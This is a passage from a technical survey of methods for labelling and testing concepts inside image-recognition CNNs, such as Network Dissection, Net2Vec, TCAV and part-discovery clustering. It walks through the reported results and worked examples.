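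In 2020, Bau and colleagues enlarged the list to 1,825 concepts by replacing the human outlines with those of a segmentation model, a program that outlines and names the things in an image. When they scored VGG-16 against this list, the 512 filters in its last convolutional layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. People no longer had to outline every test image, but they still had to label the images used to train the segmentation model, and filters can only be matched to concepts that model can name.

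Zhang and colleagues objected to the 0.5 per cent threshold because it ignores weaker activations. Zhou and colleagues tried values from 0.25 to 4 per cent and found that more filters matched general concepts, such as colours, at looser thresholds. One filter matched paintings and another matched horses at the strict threshold, but both matched brown at a looser one. Zhou and colleagues therefore favour a strict threshold, since it brings out what is distinctive about each filter. But this also means that the label "horse" describes only the filter's strongest activations.

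In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) instead cluster a filter's activations into several ranges and look for a separate explanation of each. This helps when a filter's weaker responses have a different cause from its stronger ones, but each filter then has several labels instead of one.

### Does the network use the filters with names?

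A filter could match the concept "bed" perfectly and still have no effect on the network's output. The usual test for such an effect is ablation, which Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues had done by setting feature maps to zero.

In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) used ablation, which removes filters, to test whether selective filters matter more than others. They measured class selectivity as (μ₁ − μ₂)/(μ₁ + μ₂), where μ₁ is the filter's mean activation on the image category that activates it most and μ₂ is its mean activation on all the others. A filter that averages 9 on cats and 1 on everything else scores 0.8. In a CNN trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective filters tended to do less damage (a rank correlation of −0.428). In a 50-layer CNN trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective filters did no more damage than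 removing unselective ones.

These results don't refute Network Dissection, although they are often a reason to doubt studies of single filters. Even a perfect wheel filter would have low class selectivity, and Morcos and colleagues note that they examined selectivity for categories, not features.

They also measured the damage over all categories together, whereas *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured it for each category. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. Removing a waterfall filter lowered accuracy on waterfalls by 50 points. More than half of the filters in conv5 lowered accuracy on at least one category by over 10 points when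 removed.

Removing a filter can lower the network's accuracy on any of 365 categories, and the largest drop will be large partly by chance, especially with only 200 test images per category. Zhou and colleagues therefore also ablated random directions, and the filters still caused larger drops. They then trained a simple classifier to predict, from a filter's IoU scores for all the concepts, which category would lose the most accuracy if the filter were removed. It was right for 38.7 per cent of the filters in two networks it had not been trained on. The scores therefore give some information about what a filter contributes, but they often fail to identify the category that depends on it most.

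Bau and colleagues ranked the 512 filters in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16 by how much removing each one harmed recognition of a given scene. For ski resorts, the top four filters had matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. The next table gives the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes. Guessing would give 50 per cent.

| Filters removed | Accuracy for ski resorts |
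|---|---|
| None | 81.4% |
| The 4 most important | 64.0% |
| The 20 most important | 53.5% |
| All except the 20 most important | 77.7% |

Removing the top 20 filters lowered accuracy over all 365 categories only slightly, from 53.3 to 52.6 per cent. Other scenes showed the same pattern as ski resorts. Removing each scene's top 20 filters left accuracy for that scene at 53.0 per cent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. Bau and colleagues ranked the filters on training images and measured the drop in accuracy on other images, so the effect isn't an artefact of how they selected the filters.

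But they chose these filters by their effect and only then looked at the labels, so the experiment doesn't prove that the snow filter helps by detecting snow. Their work on a generative adversarial network that produces pictures of churches comes closer. They selected 20 filters because these matched "tree". Removing them eliminated more than half of the tree pixels and left other objects intact, and the network filled in the parts of buildings that the trees had hidden. The label therefore predicted what removing the filters would change, although in a network that generates images instead of classifying them.

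*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) points out that ablating a filter can have little effect even when its function matters, because several filters may perform the same function. Ablation also can't show whether a network needed to learn selective filters, because it removes them only after training. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes how Leavitt and Morcos addressed this by penalising class selectivity during training. In a follow-up, they found that less selective networks performed better on inputs with natural corruptions. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) adds that selectivity matters early in training, so its value may depend on when it is measured. These experiments, like those of Morcos and colleagues, concern selectivity for categories and don't show what would happen to a network that could not form filters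 for parts.

### From single words to formulas

Network Dissection gives a filter one label, even if the filter responds to several things. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) allows labels that combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT, such as "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". It keeps the 0.5 per cent threshold and still uses the IoU, but computes it for the region that the whole formula describes.

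There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search. It starts with the ten best single concepts, extends each with every other concept, keeps the ten best results and repeats. They applied it to the 512 filters in the last layer of a ResNet-18 CNN trained on scenes. For one filter, which detected sports grounds, the best single concept was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts, which included baseball fields, tennis courts and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, raised the IoU to 0.17.

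On average, the IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Some increase was inevitable, since a search that allows longer formulas can still choose shorter ones when they fit better. Even at 0.099, about nine tenths of the combined area is unmatched. Beam search can also miss the best formula. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) estimates that an exhaustive search in this setting would take 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and presents a method that finds the optimum without one.

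Mu and Andreas inspected 128 of the filters, all from one layer of one network, together with their formulas. They judged that 69 per cent had learned a meaningful combination and that 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated concepts. These figures depend on human judgement because a formula alone can't show whether a filter's concepts are related. For example, "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" looks like a mixture, but the images showed that the filter responded to vertical rails, for which Broden has no label.

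These formulas still need images with the concepts outlined, as *CoSy* (2024) notes. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) gets the outlines from a model instead of people, and lets the user add or remove concepts after seeing the first results.

### Labels without outlines

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) replaced outlines with the image-and-text model CLIP. They take any set of images and any list of words, usually the 20,000 most common in English, and use CLIP to score how well each word fits each image. For each filter, they average the feature map into one number per image. They then choose the word whose scores across the images most closely follow these averages.

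Oikarinen and Weng's basic score for a word t is log p(t | B) − λ log p(t), where B is the set of images that activate the filter most and λ sets the weight of the second term. The first term rewards words that fit these images. The second penalises words, such as very general ones, that would fit the top images of almost any filter. Oikarinen and Weng tested a refined version on the 1,000 outputs of ResNet-50, whose correct names are known because each output stands for an ImageNet category. The refined score named 95 per cent of the outputs correctly when the word list consisted of those category names, compared with 16 per cent for plain cosine similarity.

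CLIP-Dissect correctly labelled 58 per cent of the outputs of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, and Network Dissection 44 per cent, although only Network Dissection used Broden's labels. But outputs are an easy test, because training forces each one to stand for a single category. Oikarinen and Weng, who developed CLIP-Dissect, judged its labels a good match for 65.5 per cent of 500 randomly chosen detectors. CLIP-Dissect took under four minutes to label five layers of ResNet-50, while Network Dissection took over four hours.

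CLIP-Dissect also loses information useful for finding parts, because averaging the feature map discards the position of each response. A filter that responds only to dogs' heads and one that responds to whole dogs can look alike if both are active in the same photographs. The refined score uses only the 100 images that activate a filter most strongly, so it again ignores weaker activations.

### Which labels deserve trust?

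As researchers developed more methods for producing labels, they also developed more ways to score the labels, and the scores often conflicted. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates why with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A filter for pets responds to the dogs and the cat.

| Proposed label | Share of the filter's images that fit the label | Share of the label's images that excite the filter | IoU |
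|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

For a filter that detects pets, only the IoU picks out "pet" as the right label. "Animal" fits just as well if we look only at the images that excite the filter, and "cat" fits just as well if we check only whether images of the concept excite it.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two tests. One removes half of a concept's labels at random, which makes the concept too narrow, and the other adds labels, which makes it too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they tried passed, including IoU, which Network Dissection uses, and the ordinary correlation coefficient. Asking people about a filter's top images failed, because it can't penalise labels that are too broad. The human check behind the figures of 71 and 91 per cent is of this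 kind. Passing the tests is only a minimum requirement, and an IoU computed from the top 0.5 per cent of activations still doesn't measure the rest.

Asking people about a wider range of images costs more. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reduces the estimated cost of such a study from $108,000 to $720 and uses the cheaper study to compare five leading methods for labelling vision models. Linear Explanations, which describe a detector by a weighted sum of concepts, clearly performed best. This fits Mu and Andreas's findings, since both methods let a label contain more than one concept.

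In the newest methods, models write the labels instead of choosing them from a list. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives a vision-language model contrastive examples (images for comparison) and tests the approach on photographs of skin lesions and everyday objects. *LINE* (2026) combines a language model with an image generator and refines each label over several rounds. It needs no training or fixed vocabulary, but it depends on models suited to the subject, which may not exist for medical or satellite images. Filters that respond to several things also remain difficult, because the search may raise its score by focusing on only one of them.

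## How are labelled concepts found when they are spread over many filters?

Network Dissection looks for one filter per concept, but Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, point out that a network may need to encode far more concepts than any layer has filters. AlexNet's conv5 has 256 filters, while Broden labels 1,197 concepts, so the layer could hold only about a fifth of them if each needed its own filter. This argument holds only if the network encodes that many concepts, and it doesn't show how they share filters. Fong and Vedaldi therefore measured how much better a combination of filters detects each concept than the best single filter does.

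### From one filter to a weighted sum

Net2Vec learns a concept vector, which holds one weight for each filter in a layer. It keeps Network Dissection's 0.5 per cent threshold. At each position, it adds up the weights of the filters that exceed their thresholds there:

M(x) = σ( Σ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

Here Aₖ(x) is the feature map of filter k for image x, Tₖ is the filter's threshold, and 1[…] equals 1 where the condition holds and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The positions where this number is above 0.5 form the predicted region of the concept.

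Suppose the vector for "dog" gives a weight of 1.5 to a fur filter, 1 to a muzzle filter and −2 to a filter for cats' ears. Where the fur and muzzle filters respond, the sum is 2.5 and the output is 0.92, so the position counts as dog. Where the fur and cat-ear filters respond, the sum is −0.5 and the output is 0.38, so it doesn't. The negative weight lets the cat-ear filter count as evidence against "dog", which isn't possible when a concept is matched to a single filter.

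Fong and Vedaldi learned these weights from Broden's outlines of 682 concepts and tested them on images held back from training. A simpler model predicts only whether a concept appears anywhere in an image:

f(x) = σ( b + Σ wₖ · āₖ(x) )

It uses āₖ(x), the average of the whole feature map, instead of thresholded activations. The term b is a learned constant. Because it needs no outlines, it also covers scenes and textures, for a total of 1,189 concepts. To find how many filters a concept needs, they kept the filters with the largest weights, positive or negative, and learned new weights for only those.

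On average, combinations of filters beat single filters at both outlining and classifying concepts, in every layer of AlexNet. For some colours, they did up to four times as well. In conv5, outlining worked best with about 8 filters for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Classification mostly levelled off by about 50 filters, and by about 15 for scenes. These figures are of the same order as the 30 to 40 filters per object that Agrawal and colleagues found, and the roughly 19 per part that Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues found.

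The result for colours is probably due in part to the threshold, which keeps each filter's mask so small that covering an average colour would take at least 18 of them. The classification model has no threshold, so its results are better evidence that several filters carry information about a concept.

In conv5, the combination of filters matched or beat the best single filter for 75.7 per cent of concepts in outlining and 88.1 per cent in classification. Most of the concepts on which it did worse were very small objects or had few training images. In classification, 103 of these 133 concepts had at most 20 images showing them. Learning 256 weights takes more data than picking one filter, so the worse results may reflect the shortage of examples more than how the network encodes the concept.

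Single filters also did worse on ordinary images than one would expect from their best examples. For many photographs of dogs, the best dog filter had an IoU of zero, often because none of its activations passed the threshold. Fong and Vedaldi therefore showed examples from each tenth of the range of non-zero scores, not only the top. The outlines of dogs and aeroplanes produced by the combination of filters were mostly recognisable even near the bottom of the range, while those from the single filter were recognisable only towards the top.

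### Filters that several concepts share

One conv5 filter responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it could count as a detector of farm animals' torsos or as a filter shared by three concepts. To see how common such sharing is, Fong and Vedaldi counted the concepts for which each filter was the best match. In AlexNet's first layer, about 15 per cent of filters were the best match for at least 20 concepts in outlining, and a similar share were the best match for at least 30 in classification. That layer has so few filters that an equal division would give each one about 11 concepts in outlining and 19 in classification. But concepts do not divide evenly among filters. In nearly every layer, a substantial share of filters were not the best match for any concept.

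Filters that match a concept well on their own still tend to have large weights in its vector. In conv5, how well a filter matched alone and the size of its weight were significantly correlated for 82 per cent of the concepts with outlines. The filters that Network Dissection matches to a concept are therefore often part of the combination, even when they are not enough alone.

Cosine similarity also measures how close two concept vectors are. In the outlining task, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81) and "horse" (0.73), while in classification they were "muzzle" (0.73) and "paw" (0.65). The difference makes sense, because an outline must cover the whole dog, whereas a classifier can use any sign that a dog is present. A classifier may even rely on things that merely accompany the concept, so a large weight doesn't prove that a filter detects the concept.

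Arithmetic on the vectors gives only weak evidence that the network builds concepts by combining others. Adding "blue" to "grass" and subtracting "green" gives a vector whose nearest concept is "sky", but the similarity is only 0.17.

### Does a concept affect the network's output?

Net2Vec measures how well a layer's filters detect a concept. TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) also estimates whether the concept influences the network's output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV for people who want to test their own concepts. The user supplies example images of the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and doesn't need to outline the concept in them.

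To test whether stripes matter for recognising zebras, TCAV runs the network on pictures of striped things and on random pictures and records a layer's activations. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's boundary is flat, and the concept vector v is perpendicular to it, pointing towards the striped examples. Unlike Net2Vec's vector, v has a separate weight for each filter at each position in the feature map.

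TCAV then calculates how the network's score for "zebra" would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction. For image x, this sensitivity is a directional derivative:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the layer's activations, h is the rest of the network up to the zebra score, and ∇h is the gradient, which lists how strongly each activation affects that score. Suppose that a layer has only two activations and v = (0.6, 0.8):

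| Zebra photograph | Gradient | Sensitivity to stripes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 2 | (1, −0.5) | 0.2 |
| 3 | (−1, −1) | −1.4 |
| 4 | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.7 |

The TCAV score is the share of photographs with a positive sensitivity, here 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Photograph 2 counts as much as photograph 1, although its sensitivity is only a tenth as large, so the score does not mean that stripes make up 75 per cent of the evidence for a zebra.

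Even a set of unrelated pictures yields a vector, and hence a score, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the scores differ significantly from 0.5, the expected score for a concept with no consistent effect. In one layer of GoogLeNet, another CNN trained on ImageNet, this test rejected "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score. Using TCAV, they also confirmed some expected links, such as red with fire engines, and found that the concept "female" was highly relevant to the category "apron".

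A controlled experiment gives better evidence than these examples because it shows roughly what the network used. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a word printed on each. The word was always correct in one training set and increasingly unreliable in the others. They then tested the networks on photographs without words, where a network that had relied on the word would lose accuracy. All the networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, but how much they relied on it for cucumbers varied. The TCAV scores followed the same pattern for both classes.

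People who looked at saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect the output, correctly judged whether the picture or the word mattered more only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. But a printed word and a picture of a cab are unusually easy to tell apart, so this experiment provides little evidence about how TCAV handles concepts that tend to occur together.

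Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy from photographs of the retina. For the mild grade, the network was sensitive to a kind of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade. The network often graded mild cases too severely, which fits the TCAV result but doesn't prove that the aneurysms were the cause.

### Splitting a category into concepts

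TCAV tests one concept at a time. *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) instead splits the network's evidence for a category into several concepts and measures how much of that evidence they leave unexplained.

In many CNNs, the last layer averages each feature map, multiplies the averages by a list of weights for the category and adds the results. Interpretable Basis Decomposition rewrites that list of weights, w, as a sum of concept vectors:

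w = s₁q₁ + s₂q₂ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each q is the vector of a labelled concept, each s is the amount of that vector included, and r is the residual, the part the concepts don't account for. For example, suppose the weights for "bedroom" are (3, 2, 1), the vector for "bed" is (1, 0, 0) and the vector for "lamp" is (0, 1, 0). The bedroom weights are three times "bed" plus twice "lamp", with (0, 0, 1) left over. If a photograph's averaged activations are (2, 1, 3), the bedroom score is 6 + 2 + 3 = 11, to which "bed" contributes 6, "lamp" 2 and the residual 3.

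Zhou and colleagues learned vectors for 660 objects and parts from Broden's outlines. For each category, they added concepts one by one, each time choosing the one that left the smallest residual. They allowed only positive amounts because a concept's absence is harder to understand than its presence. As a result, evidence against a category can end up in the residual. The concept vectors also overlap, so each concept's share depends on which others are in the sum.

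For one photograph of a living room, walls contributed 24.8 per cent of the score, a sofa 9.3 per cent and a table 6.25 per cent, with a residual of 40.2 per cent. Each contribution can be mapped back onto the image to show where it comes from. Some concepts were suspicious. For example, a VGG-16 correctly recognised a pedestrian crossing partly through the vector for "aeroplane".

Mechanical Turk workers generally found these explanations more reasonable than a plain heatmap or the labels from Network Dissection. These ratings measure how convincing the explanations are, and people may prefer a list of familiar objects whether or not it describes the network's reasoning. A more informative measure is the residual, the share of the evidence that labelled objects and parts do not account for, which averaged 65.9 per cent in a ResNet-50 trained on scenes. Zhou and colleagues note that even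 a vast vocabulary might not eliminate the residual, because networks may use features that match no human concept.

### Detecting a concept is not the same as using it

As with single filters, a concept that a linear classifier can find in a layer's activations may have no effect on the output. TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition address this by connecting the concept vector to the output, but their results depend on how accurately the label describes the vector. If the vector for "red" also points partly towards "triangle", a network that uses triangles will appear to use red.

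Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) produced this error in *Explaining Explainability*. They built Elements, a collection of artificial images of coloured and patterned shapes, in which they could control which concepts occurred together. One category was "striped triangles" of any colour. When all combinations of colour and shape were equally common, only "striped" and "triangle" had high TCAV scores across several layers. When triangles were the only shapes that could be red, "red" also scored high.

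That network missed none of the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles. Nicolson and colleagues therefore think it unlikely that the network relied on red, and attribute the high score to the overlap between the vectors. The network could still have used red as weak extra evidence without making mistakes, but a user who relied on the score would have thought red far more important than it was. When red and triangles appeared only together, their vectors became almost identical. Concepts that exclude each other also affected each other's vectors, so the vector for "red" partly meant "not blue" and "not green".

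TCAV is also limited because it relies on the gradient, which describes the effect of a very small change in the activations, whereas ablation removes a filter's response altogether. A concept could therefore have a positive score even if removing it would hardly change the network's answers.

### How reliable are concept vectors?

A concept's apparent effect on a category can also depend on the layer. In one Elements network, the concept "cross" appeared to favour the category "solid red squares" in one layer and to count against it in the next, although classifiers could detect crosses well in both. Nicolson and colleagues measured agreement between layers on a scale from 0, when the layers split evenly, to 1, when they all agree. The average was 0.84 for Elements and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23 per cent of the results for Elements and 14 per cent of those for ImageNet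 scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

TCAV's vectors have a weight for each position, so example images with stripes only on the left produce a vector for "stripes on the left". This can mislead someone who wants to test for stripes in general, but Nicolson and colleagues also made use of it. In a network they trained to recognise "striped triangles on the left", vectors for stripes on the left had high scores, while the scores for stripes on the right often did not differ from chance.

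Their test on skin cancer shows a more basic problem, which is that a concept classifier may barely detect its concept. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma and tried to find medical concepts in it, such as irregular streaks. With random images for comparison, the concept classifiers were right only 50 to 65 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. With images that doctors had marked as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60 and 75 per cent. Classifiers for irrelevant things, such as a ruler in the picture, reached 80 to 90 per cent. A TCAV score means very little when the classifier is this weak, so users should check its accuracy first.

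The random pictures are another source of error. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the variance of a concept vector falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of random examples. Their experiments on images, tables, text, and images combined with text agreed with this.

TCAV scores often did not stabilize in the same way. The score depends only on whether each sensitivity is above zero, so a sensitivity close to zero can change sign after a tiny change in the vector. In the zebra example, if another random sample changed the vector from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.4, 0.92), the sensitivity of photograph 2 would fall from 0.2 to −0.06, and the TCAV score would drop from 0.75 to 0.5. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend averaging the scores from many runs with a modest number of random examples each,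 instead of using all the examples in one run. For a stable vector, they recommend using as many examples as possible and a simpler calculation, which subtracts the average activations of the random images from those of the concept images.

More runs can't correct a misleading set of examples. If every striped example is also brown, the vector will represent a mixture of stripes and brown, and repeated runs will give similar results. Wenkmann and Garreau cite earlier work that found low similarity between vectors for the same concept from different image collections. People can also manipulate the results, and *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes attacks on concept-based tools of this kind.

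### One vector per concept, or one per image?

All these methods represent a concept by a single direction, which works badly if the network represents different examples of the concept differently. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) instead learn a separate vector for each image. They use much the same model as Net2Vec, without the thresholds, but each vector only has to separate the concept from the background in one image. They then group the vectors by similarity.

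Mikriukov and colleagues applied this to six networks, including CNNs and transformers (a different design for processing images), using outlines of 19 kinds of people, vehicles and animals. In several networks, the vectors for "car" formed separate groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars, which a single vector would have averaged together. In one layer of the object detector DETR, the vectors for cars, buses and trucks overlapped. Some of this overlap may come from the labels, because they found that annotators had marked some vehicles as both car and truck.

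A vector for one image also reflects its background. The features that separate a cat from a sofa may not separate it from a dog, so two groups of cat vectors could differ because of their backgrounds rather than because the network recognises two kinds of cat. The averaged vector of a group can outline the concept in new images, though slightly less well than Net2Vec-type vectors. The method still needs people to outline every object, but it finds the groups by the distance between vectors, without labels for them.

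## How were object parts found in activations without part labels?

Most methods that match CNN features to concepts start from concepts that people have already named or outlined. Fine-grained recognition, the task of telling apart similar categories such as bird species, gave researchers a reason to look for parts without such labels. Two kinds of sparrow may differ only in the markings on their heads, so a classifier does better if it can compare one head with another. Marking every head by hand takes a lot of work, and a CNN trained on ordinary photographs might already contain filters that respond to heads.

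### Choosing filters by where they respond

Simon, Rodner and Denzler (2014), in *Part Detector Discovery in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried this on the birds of CUB200-2011. They took a CNN of AlexNet's design that had learned from ImageNet, and used part annotations only to choose among the 256 filters of its last convolutional layer. For each filter, they added up the activations and calculated how strongly each pixel affected the total. The pixels with strong effects tend to lie close together, and the centre of the main cluster gives the filter's position in that image. For each named part, they then chose the filter k with the smallest total error:

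Σᵢ ‖μᵢₖ − zᵢ‖²

Here μᵢₖ is the position of filter k in training image i, and zᵢ is the annotated position of the part. On test images, the positions predicted by the chosen filters were off by 16 per cent of the object box's diagonal on average. The error was 18 per cent for an earlier method that copied part positions from similar training images.

Only five filters covered all 15 parts. One was the best match for the beak, throat, forehead, crown, nape, breast and both eyes, and another for the belly and both legs. The first was therefore something like a head detector, and couldn't distinguish the beak from the nape. This made little difference to species recognition. When object boxes were available in testing, accuracy was 62.5 per cent with the estimated part positions, 62.7 per cent with the annotated ones and 56.0 per cent without parts.

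Simon and colleagues also tried choosing filters without part annotations, by how close their positions were to the object's bounding box. When no boxes were given at test time, accuracy was 53.8 per cent with these filters, 60.2 per cent with filters chosen using part annotations, and 41.6 per cent without parts. A filter chosen by its closeness to the box responds somewhere on the bird, but may respond at different places on different birds.

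### Filters that keep their positions relative to each other

*Neural Activation Constellations* (Simon and Rodner, 2015) used consistency of position instead of bounding boxes. If one filter detects heads and another detects tails, their activation peaks should keep a similar arrangement from bird to bird, while the peak of a filter that detects leaves could be anywhere. The constellation model selects filters whose peaks form such an arrangement.

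It first reduces each filter to one point per image, the pixel that most affects the filter's activations. This loses information about mixed filters. If a filter responds to both the head and the leg of a cat, the model keeps only one of the two positions. The model has these variables:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μᵢₚ | Position of filter p's peak in image i |
| hᵢₚ | 1 if filter p responds in image i, otherwise 0 |
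| aᵢ | Reference point of the object in image i |
| sᵢᵥ | 1 if image i shows the object from view v, otherwise 0 |
| bᵥₚ | 1 if the model of view v includes filter p, otherwise 0 |
| dᵥₚ | Expected offset of filter p from the reference point in view v |

The CNN supplies μ and h. The other four are unknown, and the model chooses them to minimise

Σᵢ Σᵥ Σₚ sᵢᵥ bᵥₚ hᵢₚ ‖μᵢₚ − aᵢ − dᵥₚ‖²

Each image must have exactly one view, and each view a fixed number of filters. The squared distances come from assuming that every filter's peaks are normally distributed around their expected position with the same spread.

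Suppose that a bird's reference point is (0.5, 0.5) in one photograph and (0.6, 0.5) in another, as fractions of the image's width and height:

| Filter | Peak in image 1 | Peak in image 2 | Offset in image 1 | Offset in image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | (0.3, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3) | (−0.2, −0.2) | (−0.2, −0.2) |
| Tail | (0.7, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.2, 0.1) | (0.2, 0.1) |
| Leaf | (0.1, 0.9) | (0.9, 0.2) | (−0.4, 0.4) | (0.3, −0.3) |

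The head and tail filters have no error, because their offsets are the same in both images. For the leaf filter, the best single offset is the average, (−0.05, 0.05), which gives a total error of 0.49. A model with two filters would therefore select the head and tail filters.

The reference points are also unknown, so Simon and Rodner estimated the variables in turn. They initially placed each reference point at the centre of the image and chose the views and filters at random. They then repeatedly averaged the offsets, averaged the implied reference points, selected the filters with the smallest errors for each view, and assigned each image to its best-fitting view. Because the result depends on the starting values, they ran this procedure five times and kept the best solution.

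They usually gave each species five views of ten filters, and classified images with the ten filters the models used most often. As written, the objective adds no error for images where a filter is inactive, so a filter that rarely responds can look steady. Keeping the most frequently used filters probably corrects for this.

To classify a bird, they cropped patches around the ten peaks and combined the features of these patches with those of the whole image. Accuracy on CUB200-2011 was as follows:

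| Features | AlexNet | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image only | 52.2% | 71.9% |
| With patches around randomly chosen filters' peaks | 60.3% | 79.4% |
| With patches around the constellation's peaks | 68.5% | 81.0% |

The constellation accounts for about half of the total gain with AlexNet, but with VGG-19, a deeper CNN, random filters provide 7.5 of the 9.1 points gained. Some of that gain may not come from parts, since the versions with patches also used features from an automatically estimated object box. On Caltech-256, a collection of everyday objects, the constellation scored 72.6 per cent with AlexNet and random filters scored 72.4. High accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the selected filters represent parts, and Simon and Rodner did not compare the filters' positions with annotated part positions. They also recognised that equating one filter with one part was a limitation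 and suggested combining filters.

### Grouping filters by their weights

Xiao, Xu and colleagues had already used groups of filters in *The Application of Two-level Attention Models in Deep Convolutional Neural Network* (2014). They divided the filters in the fourth convolutional layer into three groups by spectral clustering, based on the cosine similarity between the filters' weights. In a CNN trained on patches of bird photographs, one group responded to heads and another to bodies.

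The full method raised accuracy on CUB200-2011 from 58.8 to 69.7 per cent with AlexNet, but most of the gain came from discarding background patches before classification, which reached 67.6 per cent without the part detectors. The evidence that the groups detect parts consists of example images. The 69.7 per cent figure is hard to compare with the constellation model's 68.5 per cent because, according to Simon and Rodner, Xiao and colleagues trained their CNN on a much larger set of bird images.

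### Clustering all the responses at one position

Both methods permanently assign a filter to one part, so neither can handle a filter that helps to represent several. In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) instead proposed that a CNN represents a part by the pattern of activations across all of a layer's filters, which they called population encoding. A layer with 512 filters produces 512 activations at each position, and they treated these as one vector.

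In a layer with three filters, the activations might be (6, 8, 0) at a car's wheel, (3, 4, 0) at a wheel in a fainter photograph and (6, 0, 8) at a headlight. Wang and colleagues scale each vector to length 1, which gives (0.6, 0.8, 0) for both wheels and (0.6, 0, 0.8) for the headlight. This removes the strength of the response but keeps the proportions, and they found that their method depended on it. The first filter has the same scaled value for wheels and headlights, so it can't distinguish them by itself, but the whole vectors differ clearly.

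Wang and colleagues collected activation vectors from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet and grouped them with k-means, which assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the average of its vectors and repeats. The algorithm does not use a vector's position in the image. They started with as many clusters as the layer had filters and merged similar ones, which left between 176 and 257 for each of six vehicle categories. They called each cluster a visual concept. Inspecting the image patches themselves, they judged that the patches looked alike for about 70 per cent of the visual concepts, compared with about 30 per cent of the single filters.

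A visual concept can serve as a part detector, because the closer a position's vector lies to the cluster's centre, the more likely the part is to be there. Wang and colleagues first tested this on PASCAL3D+ keypoints, which are marked points such as a car's headlights. A detection counted as correct if it was close enough to the marked point, for example within 56 pixels. To estimate an upper limit, they trained linear classifiers on vectors from the annotated keypoints.

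These keypoints cover little of each vehicle, so most visual concepts had no keypoint to match. The researchers therefore had people mark parts densely on about 10,000 images to create ImageNetPart, which defines 35 parts for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. The next table gives the average precision (AP, from 0 to 1) of the best detector for each part, averaged over the parts.

| Test | Best single filter | Best visual concept | Supervised classifier |
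|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoints: cars | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Keypoints: motorbikes | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Keypoints: trains | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| ImageNetPart: cars | 0.36 | 0.53 | – |
| ImageNetPart: motorbikes | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| ImageNetPart: buses | 0.43 | 0.53 | – |
| ImageNetPart: aeroplanes | 0.28 | 0.37 | – |
| ImageNetPart: bicycles | 0.75 | 0.83 | – |

Visual concepts did better than single filters on average in every row, though not for every part. On cars, they reached 0.92 for wheels, against 0.86 for single filters, but 0.27 for rear windows, against 0.30. Cars had 176 visual concepts and 512 filters, so the overall advantage doesn't come from having more candidates to choose from. But the clusters came from photographs of one category, while the filters were learned for all thousand ImageNet categories. The comparison therefore shows that the layer holds more information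 about parts than its single filters reveal, but not that the network uses these clusters.

ImageNetPart's definition of a part also suits the method. Each part is one visual pattern, often tied to a viewpoint, and may combine several things, such as a headlight with its surroundings or a bumper with the ground below it. Patches in a cluster look alike, so they are more likely to match such a part than a part whose appearance changes with viewpoint. When Wang and colleagues tested each car keypoint only from its best viewpoint, the average for visual concepts rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

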